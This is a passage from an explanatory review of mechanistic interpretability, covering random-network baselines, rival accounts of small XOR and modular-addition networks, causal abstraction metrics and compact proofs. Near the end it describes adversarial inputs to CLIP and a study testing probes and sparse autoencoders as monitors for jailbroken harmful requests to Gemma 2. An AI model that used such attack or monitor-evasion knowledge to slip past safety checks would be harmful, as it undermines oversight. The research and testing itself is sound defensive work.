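The random layer changes the features' directions but not their values, z. In the example of three colours stored as arrows on a flat sheet, the layer moves and stretches the arrows, but each colour still has one. Real layers also apply non-linear functions, and in small experiments random non-linear layers sometimes made the activations look sparser than their input.

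The label "papers" can therefore be correct for a feature in a random network. The word has its own embedding, the random layers pass that information along, and the feature is active when the word appears. The noise control scores near chance because its tokens have no consistent embeddings. A correct label does not show that training produced the feature or that the network uses it.

For this reason, researchers should compare the results from a trained network with those from random ones. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* reports three such comparisons, each using 100 randomised networks.

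| What the probes predicted | Result |
|---|---|
| Whether a film review is favourable, from BERT | Every trained layer beat guessing, but none was statistically distinguishable from the random networks |
| Parts of speech, from BERT | Only the middle layers beat the random networks |
| Latitude and longitude of places, from a small Pythia network | The final layers clearly beat networks with random layers and learned embeddings |

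In the last comparison, the embeddings alone accounted for about 45% of the variation in location. Random layers reduced this to about 38%. A researcher who compared the trained network only with guessing would have credited its layers with geographical knowledge that was mostly already in the embeddings.

The film-review result doesn't show that BERT learned nothing about sentiment. Words like "awful" indicate the reviewer's opinion and remain detectable after passing through random layers, so a trained network has little room to do better. A more informative test would use sentences whose sentiment depends on how the words combine.

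### Explanations as estimates

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* proposes that researchers treat an explanation as an estimate, as a statistician treats an average calculated from a sample. They would first state which questions about the network the account should answer, which accounts they will consider, and how they measure errors. The questions can include interventions, such as what the network would output if unit B were 2. The error of an account e is then

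L(e) = the average, over all the questions, of the difference between the network's answer and the answer e gives.

If the questions are swaps of activations and each wrong answer counts as 1, the error L(e) is one minus the interchange intervention accuracy. The problem is identifiable if exactly one account has the lowest error, apart from differences that everyone agrees to ignore. If several tie, researchers should report all of them, not just the one their method returned.

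More data will help when an estimate is unstable because the sample was small, but not when even the best account fits poorly, when several accounts fit equally well, or when the score doesn't measure what the researchers claim. The last problem arises, for example, when they treat a probe's accuracy as proof that the network uses the information.

The proposal is sensible, but its margins of uncertainty cover only the accounts someone thought to include. Researchers can also choose questions that favour their preferred account. The paper acknowledges this and recommends that they disclose the choice. It adds the useful rule that if some account answers every question perfectly, asking more questions can rule out rivals but never create new ones.

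### Two accounts of one small network

A network small enough to work out by hand shows how two accounts can tie. Its task is exclusive or, usually written XOR, which means answering yes when exactly one of two inputs is 1. It has two hidden units,

U = max(0, first input − second input)
V = max(0, second input − first input),

and it answers yes if U + V is above 0.5.

| Inputs | U | V | U + V | Answer |
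|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | No |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | Yes |
| 0, 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | Yes |
| 1, 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | No |

Suppose one researcher says that the network answers yes when at least one of the units U and V is on, and another says when exactly one is on. Both accounts give the right answer for every input, because no input turns on both units. Ablating units by setting them to zero can't distinguish the accounts either, because turning units off never leaves both U and V on.

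Copying an activation from another input can distinguish the "at least one" account from the "exactly one" account. If we run the network on 1, 0 and give V its value from 0, 1, both units are on, their sum is 2 and the network outputs yes. Only the "at least one" account predicts this. But there are 32 ways to copy one unit's activation from one of the four inputs to another (counting copies from an input to itself), and only two of them turn both units on. The false "exactly one" account would still have an interchange intervention accuracy of 30/32, or 94%, so anyone who reported only the average would probably accept it.

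These two accounts conflict because they predict different results for the same intervention. But "the network reports whether its inputs differ" is compatible with the "at least one" account, because it describes the network at a coarser level and predicts nothing about U or V. A person can believe both, just as a gas can be described by its pressure and also by its molecules. A reader who meets two accounts of one network should look for an intervention for which they predict different results.

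How much a conflict between accounts matters depends on what people want to do with them. No input activates both U and V, so either account can predict the unaltered network's answers, but someone who plans to edit the network can't treat the two as interchangeable.

Accounts can also fit equally well when a network has a spare pathway, like the duplicate circuits that Wang and colleagues imagined. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* describes a network that copies its single input to two units, A and B, and turns its output on if either is on. A circuit containing only A or only B reproduces the behaviour. Choosing the smallest circuit would rule out the correct account, which includes both units, and give no reason to prefer A or B, because they are interchangeable. Forcing A on while the input is off turns the output on, which refutes the account with only B, and the same experiment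 on B refutes the account with only A.

### Counting the accounts of tiny networks

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, searched systematically for rival accounts. They trained a network to compute XOR, using two hidden layers of three units each so that the network was small enough to list every possible circuit. They kept each circuit that still gave the right answers after they deleted the rest of the network, then looked for ways to read its units as logic gates such as "and" and "or".

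They found 85 circuits that worked perfectly, with an average of about 536 consistent readings each and 45,543 in all. They also tried the reverse, starting with two possible algorithms for XOR and searching for units that could carry out the steps. Both algorithms fitted with perfect interchange intervention accuracy, in a total of 159 ways.

Larger networks had more accounts. As each hidden layer grew from two units to five, the median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of ways to place an algorithm rose from 8 to 3,700. No network had only one circuit reading. Several accounts also turned up in random networks that happened to compute a logic gate without training.

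Méloux and colleagues call two accounts incompatible if they are meant to explain the same behaviour in the same way but name different algorithms or put the same algorithm in different places. This is looser than requiring them to predict different results for some intervention, and the published examples include both harmless and real differences. In one network, two of the algorithms that fitted, "not both, and at least one" and "neither both nor none", are the same rule in different words. Their placements use the same units but swap the meanings of on and off, so no intervention could tell them apart.

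Other accounts conflict in the same way as the two accounts of U and V. For one circuit in that network, the researchers list 24 readings. The first says that the output unit is on when its first incoming unit is off. The second adds that the other incoming unit must be on. These readings disagree only when both incoming units are off, a state that no input produces but an experimenter could. The totals therefore overstate the number of real conflicts by an unknown amount. They also omit accounts in which a gate is spread over several units, because the researchers did not consider such gates.

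The counts are hard to extrapolate to large networks. Fewer accounts fit networks that had to compute several logic gates at once, at least up to four gates, perhaps because these networks had less spare capacity. A language network performs a huge number of tasks, but it also has far more units. Méloux and colleagues also tested a larger network, which told handwritten zeros from ones, and found 3,209 working circuits in its last few layers alone. Their results refute the assumption that only one account can pass the field's usual tests, but they don't show that better tests would also fail to single one out.

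### Matching any algorithm to any network

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, studied what happens to interchange interventions when researchers may use any reversible map between the network and the account. This "alignment map" converts a layer's activations into new numbers, some of which stand for a variable in the account. Researchers replace those numbers with the ones from another input, convert everything back, and run the rest of the network.

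One theorem shows that, under five assumptions, any algorithm for a task perfectly matches any network that performs the task if there is no limit on the map between them.

1. The possible inputs can be listed one by one, even if the list never ends. Texts can be, since each is a finite string of symbols.
2. No two inputs produce the same activations at any layer, so every layer retains full information about the input.
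3. At every layer, some setting of the activations would produce each possible output.
4. The network has enough layers and units to place the algorithm's steps in order.
5. The network gives the right answers.

The theorem holds because an unlimited map can do what a clerk with two lists could do. One list gives the network's activations for every input, and the other gives, for each output, some activations that would produce it. When researchers swap a variable, the clerk uses the first list to identify the inputs involved, works out what the algorithm would answer, and uses the second list to find activations that make the network give that answer. The network then appears to follow the algorithm, even though the clerk worked out the answer.

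The assumption that different inputs produce different activations is essential. In the small XOR network, the inputs 0, 0 and 1, 1 both leave U and V at zero, so no map, however complicated, can always recover the first input from the hidden layer. An account on which the layer stores that input must therefore fail. Large language networks seem to lose much less information about their inputs. Sutter and colleagues prove that, ignoring rounding, transformers, the usual design for language networks, almost certainly keep different inputs distinct before training.

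The theorem proves only that a perfect map exists, not that it can be found from a limited number of examples. The researchers therefore trained maps on some examples and tested them on others. They used the indirect-object task, with an account in which one variable records the order of the names. With non-linear maps, the account scored 100% on Pythia networks with random weights, which cannot do the task. Those networks don't meet the theorem's fifth assumption, so the problem also occurs in practice where the theorem doesn't apply.

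In another task, a network had to say whether two pairs of items matched, with the items equal in both pairs or unequal in both. Non-linear maps scored over 80% on a random network. But one account stayed near 50% with every kind of map, even though the information it needed seemed to be present. The researchers attributed this to the limited size of their non-linear map. So even when a powerful map fails, the failure may be due more to the map than to the network.

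### Limits on the maps

The obvious reply is to allow only simple maps, usually linear ones, in which each new number is a weighted sum of the old ones. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) says this is somewhat plausible, because later parts of a system can easily read information that is available linearly. The experiments by Sutter and colleagues give a better reason. On the indirect-object task, linear maps scored close to 100% only once a Pythia network had finished training, and their score rose roughly in step with the network's ability. The most powerful non-linear maps scored nearly 100% from the start of training. Passing the test with a linear map is therefore much stronger evidence, because networks that can't do the task usually fail the test.

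But a network may store information in a form that linear maps miss. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* cites small networks that do this after being trained to repeat sequences of symbols. In August 2025 it reported no known case in a large language network where a variable with a causal role was stored non-linearly. Sutter and colleagues cite several studies as strong evidence that networks encode some concepts non-linearly. Their dilemma is that linear maps may miss a true account, while unrestricted maps accept every false one, and no principle determines which maps in between to allow.

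Linear maps can also give false positives. *Parasite Features* (2026) shows that they can link causally unrelated features so that the features together imitate the variable a researcher is looking for. In one experiment, the map made the gender of a sentence's subject appear to control whether the verb was singular or plural. Rotations, a more restricted kind of linear map, were less prone to this but failed on tasks that needed more flexibility. The paper recommends using more flexible maps when simple ones fail, and checking carefully for spurious pathways.

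Researchers could set the limit by experiment, trying maps of increasing complexity on networks that can't do the task and using only the maps that fail on those networks. This would not catch every parasitic feature, but it would stop researchers from counting a pass that any network could achieve.

Even perfect agreement under interventions doesn't establish where the network keeps each of the account's variables. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) explains that the agreement stays exact if one re-expresses the network's variables reversibly and translates the interventions to match. A claim about location also requires that each variable in the account have its own block of the network's variables, with no overlap between blocks.

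### Whether two networks share an account

Limiting the maps also doesn't rule out using a network's own list of weights as the account of it. The map can then leave every activation unchanged, so every intervention has the same effect on the network and the account. The account is perfectly faithful and complete under the simplest possible map, but it explains nothing because it keeps every detail. A definition of a good account therefore has to limit how much detail the account can include.

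Whether two networks work in the same way also depends on the level of detail at which they are compared. No two different networks match if every weight counts, but all networks that solve the task match if only correct answers count. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, tie each interpretation to a chosen level of abstraction and warn that equivalence has pathological consequences without one. They count two interpretations as equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other.

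Nobody can check every such network, so the researchers estimate equivalence from a sample. They make variants of each network by altering parts that don't affect its behaviour. They then measure whether a network's activations are closer to those of its own variant or to those of the other network, allowing for linear transformations. The two networks score 0 if the variant is always closer, and 1 if it is closer only half the time, which means they are indistinguishable by this measure.

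To test the method, Sun and Toneva wrote six procedures for checking whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 once. Four procedures sorted the list and two looked for duplicates by counting. The researchers built 100 networks for each procedure, all at least 96% accurate. Pairs of networks with the same procedure scored high. Pairs with different sorting procedures averaged 0.43, and pairs of one sorting and one counting network averaged 0.01. By examining the networks' internals, the method could therefore tell apart procedures that were indistinguishable from the networks' answers alone.

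They also compared GPT-2 and Pythia networks on the indirect-object task, for which earlier researchers had found different circuits in the two families. The average score was 0.13 between families, but 0.73 and 0.92 within them. This suggests that researchers could study a small Pythia network and apply what they learn to a larger one.

The method depends on earlier work, because researchers must already know which parts they can alter without affecting the behaviour. For the indirect-object task, Sun and Toneva took this information from published circuits, so a mistake in a circuit could produce misleading variants. Researchers also can't tell from the score what the shared account is. If they have misunderstood the small Pythia network, a high score gives them grounds to apply the same misunderstanding to the large one.

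## Evidence from small networks whose algorithm can be checked

Researchers can check an account most thoroughly when the network is small, every possible input can be listed, and mathematicians already know ways to solve the task. Since 2023, several teams have studied such networks, often trained on the same task, and the accounts have changed as the checks became stricter.

### Addition on a circle

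To add two numbers modulo a prime p, divide their sum by p and keep the remainder, so 5 + 4 = 2 modulo 7. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a small transformer to add modulo 113. It had one layer of attention heads followed by one layer of 512 neurons, and its training data contained 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers. The network soon memorised those pairs, but only began to get the others right after about 10,000 passes through the training data. Researchers call this delayed generalisation "grokking".

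In their account, the network places each number on a circle, like the hours on a clock face. The number a sits at the angle wa, where w = 2πk/113 and the whole number k, the frequency, sets how far apart neighbouring numbers are. The network represents the angle by its cosine and sine, then combines the two numbers using the identities

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)
sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb).

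Finally, it gives each possible answer c a score proportional to

cos(w(a + b − c)),

which reaches its maximum of 1 when c is right. The network does this at five frequencies and adds up the scores.

Working modulo 7 with k = 1, the number 5 has cosine −0.22 and sine −0.97, and 4 has cosine −0.90 and sine −0.43. The cosine for their sum is (−0.22)(−0.90) − (−0.97)(−0.43) = −0.22, and the sine is 0.97, which is the position of 2. The answer 2 scores 1, while its neighbours 1 and 3 score 0.62. Adding a second circle with k = 2 raises the right answer's score to 2, and no other answer scores above 0.40. Extra frequencies matter more modulo 113, where a single circle with k = 1 would give the neighbouring answers a score of 0.998.

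The evidence for this account is unusually good. A formula with five cosines accounts for 95% of the variation in the network's logits across all pairs of numbers and possible answers, about 1.4 million values. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the logits made the network's predictions much worse. When Nanda and colleagues removed all five from the neurons' activations, the network did worse than random guessing.

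Keeping only the five frequencies in the logits reduced the prediction error by 70%. This strongly supports the claim that the five frequencies produce the right answers. It also shows that the account of the output is incomplete, since the network does something else that slightly harms its performance.

The account also helped to explain grokking, the network's sudden improvement on unfamiliar pairs. Nanda and colleagues measured how well earlier versions of the network did using only the five frequencies. This score began to improve after about 1,400 passes through the data, thousands of passes before the sudden improvement, which came as training removed what the network had memorised.

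Nanda and colleagues showed that a simple formula in sines and cosines of one frequency fitted most neurons well, and replacing those 433 neurons with their formulas raised the prediction error by only 3%. But each neuron simply adds up its inputs and replaces negative totals with zero, and Nanda and colleagues did not explain how a layer of such neurons produces the terms the algorithm needs.

### Clocks and pizzas

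In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained similar networks to add modulo 59. Some had ordinary attention, like Nanda's network, while others had constant attention, which always gives the two numbers equal weight. The paper calls Nanda's algorithm the clock. It has to multiply information about one number by information about the other. Ordinary attention can help with this multiplication, but constant attention can't.

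They found that the networks with constant attention used a different method, which they call the pizza. It starts from the same circle but takes the point halfway between the two numbers. For all pairs with the same sum, these midpoints lie on one line through the centre, so the network can find the sum by working out which line the midpoint is on. The score for an answer c is

|cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c)).

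The first factor is the midpoint's distance from the centre, and the second is the clock's score. For example, 5 + 4 and 6 + 3 both equal 2 modulo 7, but with k = 1 the first factor is 0.90 for 5 + 4 and only 0.22 for 6 + 3. The method fails completely for numbers directly opposite each other on the circle. On a clock face, the midpoint of 1 and 7 is the centre, as is that of 2 and 8, although the sums differ.

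Both algorithms start with circles, so finding circles in a network does not show which one it uses. Zhong and colleagues needed measurements that would differ between the two algorithms.

| Measurement | Expected for a clock | Expected for a pizza | Ordinary attention | Constant attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers arranged in circles | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Similarity of the output's response to small changes in each number's embedding | Low | Near 100% | 33% | 99% |
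| Independence of the right answer's logit from a − b (0 to 1) | High | Low | 0.85 | 0.17 |

They also restricted the constant-attention network to one circle at a time. With the main circle alone, it got 33% of sums right, and its accuracy fell to zero for certain differences between the two numbers, as the pizza account predicts. With three circles, it got 91% right, because pairs that are opposite on one circle need not be opposite on another.

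After the team isolated a circle, the pizza formula accounted for 99% of the variation in this network's logits, but the clock formula still accounted for about 75%. Someone who had considered only the clock formula might have accepted that 75% and attributed the rest to noise.

Much of the earlier account still held, including the circles, the small set of frequencies and the cosine that picks out the answer. Nanda's description of a network with ordinary attention also held. But networks trained on this task do not all use the same algorithm. Zhong and colleagues found that small changes in a network's width or attention strength could switch it from one algorithm to the other. Some networks ran several imperfect versions of the pizza algorithm in parallel, and others did not arrange the numbers in circles at all.

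### How the neurons carry out the pizza step

The pizza network has to turn the midpoint's angle, w(a + b)/2, into the full angle, w(a + b). Zhong and colleagues ran every pair of numbers through the layer of neurons and confirmed that it does this. In *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024), Yip, Agrawal and colleagues worked out how the layer does it.

They found that each neuron mostly handles one frequency and has its own offset, an angle φ that it adds to the midpoint's angle. The neuron's effect on the score for an answer c depends on a second offset, which is almost exactly twice the first. Adding up the neurons then approximates an integral over all values of φ in a full turn:

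∫ max(0, cos(w(a + b)/2 + φ)) × cos(wc + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ cos(w(a + b − c)).

An integral measures the area under a curve, counting any part below zero as negative. Adding the areas of narrow rectangles gives an estimate of it, and each neuron contributes one rectangle. If a + b and c are both 0, the exact area is 0.67, while eight evenly spaced neurons would give 0.79 and 24 would give 0.68. In the network that Yip and colleagues studied most closely, the offsets for one frequency were about 0.054 radians apart on average, close enough for more than a hundred rectangles in a full turn. They confirmed their results on another 150 networks.

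This closer look supported the pizza formula and supplied a mechanism for it, but also led to a correction, because the logits of supposed pizza networks looked more like the clock's than the formula predicted. Yip and colleagues attribute this to the networks also using twice each main frequency. When two numbers are opposite on a circle, the pizza's first factor is 0 at the main frequency but 1 at twice that frequency. Zhong and colleagues had noticed companion circles at twice the main frequency but judged that they contributed little to the final predictions. The disagreement may partly reflect differences between the networks, but it shows that a component one team reasonably set aside can matter in another team's account.

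### One algorithm at a coarser level

*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) proposes that the apparently different solutions share one abstract algorithm. It compares this algorithm to the Chinese remainder theorem, which shows how to identify a number from its remainders after division by several other numbers. Each frequency gives high scores to a spread-out set of possible answers, and only the right answer scores highly at every frequency.

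This proposal can be true even though the clock and the pizza are different. Both combine partial information from several frequencies, but they obtain it differently and work poorly on different pairs of numbers. The shared description can help explain why networks trained on this task need several frequencies, but predicting which sums will fail after damage to a circle requires knowing which version the network uses.

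Multiplication modulo a prime gives another example of an account at the wrong level, or at least in the wrong terms. According to *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026), earlier work suggested that networks trained to multiply used nearly all the frequencies and had a much less interpretable algorithm than those trained to add. But researchers had arranged the numbers in the order that suits addition. Modulo 7, one can instead list the nonzero numbers as successive powers of 3, which gives 1, 3, 2, 6, 4, 5. To multiply 4 (3 to the power 4) by 5 (3 to the power 5), we add the powers to get 9, then subtract 6 because the list repeats every six steps. The answer is 3 to the power 3, which is 6, the remainder when 20 is divided by 7.

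Analysed in these terms, the network again has a few clear frequencies and reduces multiplication to addition, so Nanda's circles are useful for this task after all. The earlier difficulty was evidence that one description of the network was poor, not that no simple one existed. Here the better description came from the mathematics of multiplication, but for a task such as detecting sarcasm it would be harder to know where to look for one.

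### Turning an account into a guarantee

In 2024, Jason Gross and colleagues proposed testing an account more strictly by using it to prove that the network performs well. They tried this on small networks trained to find the largest of several numbers. Running every possible input through a small network establishes its accuracy without any understanding of how it works. A compact proof uses the account to cover many inputs at once, so it needs less computation. It establishes a lower bound, a level that the accuracy cannot fall below.

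Suppose a network adds modulo 7 using the pizza formula with two equally weighted frequencies, k = 1 and k = 2. The formula gives the right answer a higher logit than any other answer, and the gap between the top two logits depends only on the difference between the two numbers being added. If researchers can prove from the weights that each of the network's logits is within some margin of the formula's, the network must be right whenever the gap is more than twice that margin.

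| Difference between the numbers, modulo 7 | Number of sums | Lead of the right answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7 | 1.60 |
| 1 or 6 | 14 | 1.10 |
| 2 or 5 | 14 | 0.51 |
| 3 or 4 | 14 | 0.76 |

With a proven margin of 0.45, a sum is guaranteed correct only if its lead exceeds 0.90, which holds for 21 of the 49 sums, or 43%. A margin of 0.30 guarantees 35 sums, or 71%, and a margin of 0.20 guarantees all 49. The network may have been right on every sum in all three cases, but a better account raises the accuracy that researchers can prove, and they need to check only four leads instead of 49 sums.

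Yip and colleagues applied the idea to the layer of neurons. They bounded the difference between the sum of the rectangles and the true integral. They wanted the amount of computation to grow with the number of neurons plus the number of possible answers (512 + 59), without having to run all 3,481 pairs of numbers through every neuron. They count a bound as informative if the possible error is smaller than the typical size of the integral. If the offsets were evenly spaced at 0.054 radians, their simplest bound would limit the error to about 20% of that size. The real offsets are less evenly spaced, so the bound is looser.

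A compact proof holds for every input, including unusual ones that an average score on sampled inputs could miss. But a useful proof can be hard to get even from a good account. The proof must allow for the worst case wherever the account leaves something out, so several small omissions can make the bound useless even if their effects cancel out in practice.

### Two accounts of how networks combine shuffles

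Combining shuffles is a harder task than addition. There are 120 ways to shuffle five cards, and doing one shuffle after another always has the same effect as some single shuffle. The 120 shuffles form what mathematicians call a group. Researchers have trained networks to take two shuffles and output the single shuffle that has the same effect. There are 14,400 possible pairs.

*A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) extended Nanda's approach to groups. In the paper's account, the network represents each shuffle as a matrix, a square table of numbers, so that multiplying matrices corresponds to combining shuffles. To score a possible answer, the network in effect performs the two shuffles, undoes that answer and measures how close the cards are to where they started. With the simplest matrices for this task, this measure is the number of cards back in place. The right answer puts back all five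 cards, while a wrong one puts back at most three, because exactly one card can't be out of place.

In 2024, Dashiell Stander and colleagues gave a different account of the same kind of network. They thought the neurons used cosets, which are sets of related shuffles, such as all those that move the top card to third place. If one shuffle moves the top card to third place and the next moves the third card to fifth, the combined shuffle must move the top card to fifth. Enough facts like this identify the combined shuffle.

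Both teams supported their accounts with interventions, but the two accounts can be hard to tell apart. With the simplest matrices, the number of cards back in place equals the number of facts about single cards that the candidate gets right. The two methods then give every candidate the same score, so distinguishing them requires looking at what the individual neurons do, not just at the final scores.

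Later in 2024, Wilson Wu and colleagues re-examined the networks and found structure that both teams had missed. Their account keeps the matrices but adds a small set of directions that the shuffles rearrange, much as they rearrange cards. This explains why cosets also appear. They then turned each account into a compact proof. The proof from their own account ran three times as fast as checking every pair and guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks they had trained. They could not get a useful bound from the earlier accounts alone.

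This is good evidence that the earlier accounts lacked something important, but not that everything in them was false. An account can be true and still leave out too much for a proof, and a team may try harder to find proofs for its own account. There is also some doubt about the new account. For the other 55% of networks, the guarantee was below 95%, either because those networks worked somewhat differently or because the proof assumed too much error. Still, the researchers could use the proofs to compare the accounts after interventions had appeared to support both.

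### Planting false accounts in known systems

Compact proofs are currently practical only for small networks, so most researchers will continue to rely on test scores. In *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems*, Méloux, Pimentel and colleagues (2026) tested which scores deserve trust. They collected ten simulated systems with accepted high-level explanations. One was a gas, simulated molecule by molecule and described by a gas law. Another was an old computer processor, simulated transistor by transistor and described by its logic gates or instructions. They also wrote false explanations of these systems and scored the true and false explanations on more than thirty measures.

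One system was a network built with Tracr, a program that translates a known algorithm directly into a transformer's weights, so researchers can compare any account of the network with that algorithm. The network ranked the numbers in a list, turning 7, 2, 5 into 2, 0, 1. Networks built this way are useful for catching bad methods, but they may be easier to explain than trained ones because someone designed their parts to carry out separate steps.

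The most informative experiments used six small systems, each with one planted fault. The false explanations either matched the systems' ordinary behaviour or failed only under particular interventions. Measures that compared outputs, responses to changed inputs or stored information did not consistently catch the faults. The table compares interchange intervention accuracy with a new measure that Méloux and colleagues call the causal abstraction error.

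| Planted fault | Interchange intervention accuracy | New measure without disturbing omitted parts | Full new measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| An omitted variable affects the result | Missed | Missed | Caught |
| Two omitted parts form a backup route | Missed | Missed | Caught |
| An intermediate value is wrong, but a later step corrects it | Missed | Caught | Caught |
| Two separate effects appear as a chain | Caught | Caught | Caught |
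| The rule is wrong for a state that never occurs naturally | Caught | Caught | Caught |
| A chain appears as two separate effects | Missed | Caught | Caught |

The new measure sets one or more of the account's variables to chosen values, makes the matching changes in the system, and averages the difference between the results. The full version also disturbs the parts the account leaves out, which is how it detected the hidden variable and the backup route.

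Swapping activations between runs may not be enough to expose a wrong intermediate value. The real system doubles its input and then adds 3. The false explanation triples the input, takes two thirds of that, and adds 3. For an input of 6, the intermediate values are 12 and 18, but both give 15. Copying the intermediate value from a run with input 2 gives 4 in the system and 6 in the explanation, and both then give 7. Setting the value to 12 in both separates them, because the system gives 15 and the explanation gives 11. However, the two intermediate values could be the same quantity in different units. If the map between the system and the explanation converted those units, the explanation would be correct, so the verdict depends on which map is specified.

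Méloux and colleagues' results strongly support testing an account by disturbing the parts it omits. They are weaker evidence that the new measure is the best one, since the same team designed both the measure and the tests. On most of the ten main systems, the check on omitted parts had no effect because the account omitted nothing. None of the ten was a trained neural network, and the team acknowledges that a contrived enough map could still make a bad account pass.

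For most of the systems, 30 interventions were enough to catch a false explanation reliably, but rare faults required more. In the ranking network, Méloux and colleagues tested an account that was wrong only when the first number in the list was the smallest. In a list of 15 numbers, that happens one time in 15, and they needed about 38 interventions to have a 95% chance of catching the fault. At the same ratio, a fault that appears on one input in a million would require about 2.5 million interventions.

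### From small networks to large ones

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, and Laura Hiscott doubt that this kind of work can succeed for large networks. In AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025), they write that an advanced network's weights take up terabytes, while an explanation that a person can keep in mind might take up less than a kilobyte, which is a billionth of a terabyte. They argue that if such a short explanation could capture what the network does, we could probably replace the network with something far simpler. They also argue that compression loses edge cases, the unusual situations where safety problems often arise.

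The usual reply is that an account covers one behaviour, not the whole network. Nanda's network has about 227,000 weights, and five frequencies with their strengths reproduce 95% of the variation in its logits. We could replace that network with one line of ordinary code that adds modulo 113. A large network might have a million behaviours, each with a one-kilobyte account. No one could keep the full gigabyte in mind, but a person could still read a single account, such as the one about closing brackets.

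This reply rebuts the claim that short accounts must be false or useless. It gives less support to safety claims that depend on completeness, because the million accounts together might still leave out how the behaviours interact.

Even an account of a single behaviour can miss edge cases. AI Frontiers cites a 2023 study of the language network Chinchilla, in which researchers spent months identifying the parts involved in one task. When they changed the task's format slightly, those parts did less well, which suggests that others were involved too. A computer can find every such exception for addition modulo 113 by checking all 12,769 pairs, but a language network has too many possible inputs to check them all.

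Success on small networks is weak evidence that researchers will succeed on large ones. Researchers chose modular addition partly because mathematicians already understood it, and the network was trained on a task with a single exact rule. Nanda and colleagues note that larger networks use more and larger circuits, and that their own analysis took a lot of manual work. Much of what a language network does may not follow a rule as simple as a rotation, and where it does, we may not know which mathematics would reveal the rule.

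Failures on small networks are more informative about large ones than successes are. A measure that misses a backup route in a system with a handful of variables could easily miss one among billions of weights. Similarly, the clock formula has a 75% fit to a pizza network, which uses a different algorithm, so a comparable score on a language network could also come from a wrong account. It is much harder to find out what the other 25% is in a language network.

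## Evidence from predicting new behaviour and from practical use

An account of a network is more convincing if people can use it to learn something they didn't know, such as which inputs will make the network fail. Since 2025 researchers have also asked whether such accounts help with practical tasks, and how strongly success at one of those tasks supports the account.

### Predictions, new inputs and baselines

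A researcher who already knows a result can adjust an account until it fits. Suppose a researcher uses an account to predict whether a neuron will be active on each of five photographs. Someone tossing a coin has a 1 in 32 chance of getting all five right, so luck is a poor explanation of five correct predictions made in advance. But if the researcher sees the five results first and then tries 100 accounts that are no better than coin tosses, the chance that at least one fits is 1 − (31/32)¹⁰⁰, or about 96%. If a true account always fits, the likelihood ratio is 32 for the predictions made in advance and only about 1.04 for a fit found afterwards.

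Known results can be strong evidence for an account that leaves no room for adjustment, as Bohr's factor for ionised helium did. The date of a prediction therefore doesn't matter in itself, but writing the prediction down first is the easiest way to convince other people that nobody adjusted the account to fit the result.

As with labels for neurons, a fair test also needs inputs unlike the ones that suggested the account, and a baseline, which is a simpler method that ignores the network's internals. In an invented example, a team uses its account to predict which of 100 questions a network will get wrong. The network gets half of them wrong, and the team predicts 80 of the outcomes correctly, compared with the 50 expected from coin tosses. A colleague who reads only the questions, and guesses that the network will fail the hard ones, predicts 76 correctly. The team makes 20 errors and the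 colleague makes 24, a difference that luck could easily explain.

The comparison tests whether looking inside the network helped. It doesn't test whether the account is true, because even a true account may add nothing if the behaviour was already easy to predict from the outside.

### Failures that researchers predicted and then produced

Some early successes came from image networks. In 2019 Shan Carter and colleagues published an "activation atlas" of InceptionV1, a map of pictures showing what different activation patterns respond to. They noticed that one of the pictures associated with "great white shark" rather than "grey whale" looked like a baseball. They pasted a baseball into a photograph of a grey whale, and the network's classification changed to great white shark, then to baseball when they made the ball larger.

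Few people would think of testing a whale classifier with a baseball, so the atlas probably suggested something new. But a computer could also find a patch that causes a misclassification by trying thousands, and the atlas should have been compared with that search. A few published examples also can't show how often such predictions fail.

In 2021, Gabriel Goh and colleagues studied CLIP, an OpenAI network that learned to match pictures with captions, and found a neuron that responded both to piggy banks and to the characters "$$$". This suggested that writing dollar signs across a picture of something else would make CLIP classify it as a piggy bank, and CLIP did classify a poodle covered in dollar signs that way. The researchers also stuck a handwritten "iPod" label on an apple, which changed CLIP's top answer from "Granny Smith", with a probability of 85.6%, to "iPod", with 99.7%.

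Across many photographs, the trick worked about 95% of the time with the word "trash" (the target was a waste container) but only about 36% of the time with dollar signs. The lower rate is still far above chance, which supports the claim that dollar signs push CLIP towards "piggy bank", but other parts of the network often outweigh that push. The iPod label is weaker evidence for the value of studying neurons, because anyone who knew that CLIP had learned from captions might have guessed that it would read labels.

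### Detecting harmful intent

In 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested sparse autoencoders on a practical task, detecting when a user's request has a harmful purpose. They compared autoencoder features with a linear probe, which learns one fixed weight for each activation. The probe reads the network's internals, but using it doesn't require an account of them.

The training set contained 4,046 requests to the language network Gemma 2. Some harmful requests came with jailbreaks, wordings designed to get around a network's safety training. Some harmless requests contained alarming text but only asked for something like a word count. Another 3,850 requests came from different collections and used jailbreaks that were not in the training set.

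The linear probe did better than the autoencoder on these new requests, although the researchers had expected the reverse. They had reasoned that if harmful intent is a combination of a few simple concepts, a detector that can use only a few features should be less likely to pick up accidents of the training data. The probe scored above 0.999, where the score is the chance that a harmful request gets a higher rating than a harmless one. Detectors that used one autoencoder feature couldn't fit the training data. Those with about 20 features fitted it well but did distinctly worse on the new requests. Further training of the autoencoder on conversations closed only about half the gap.

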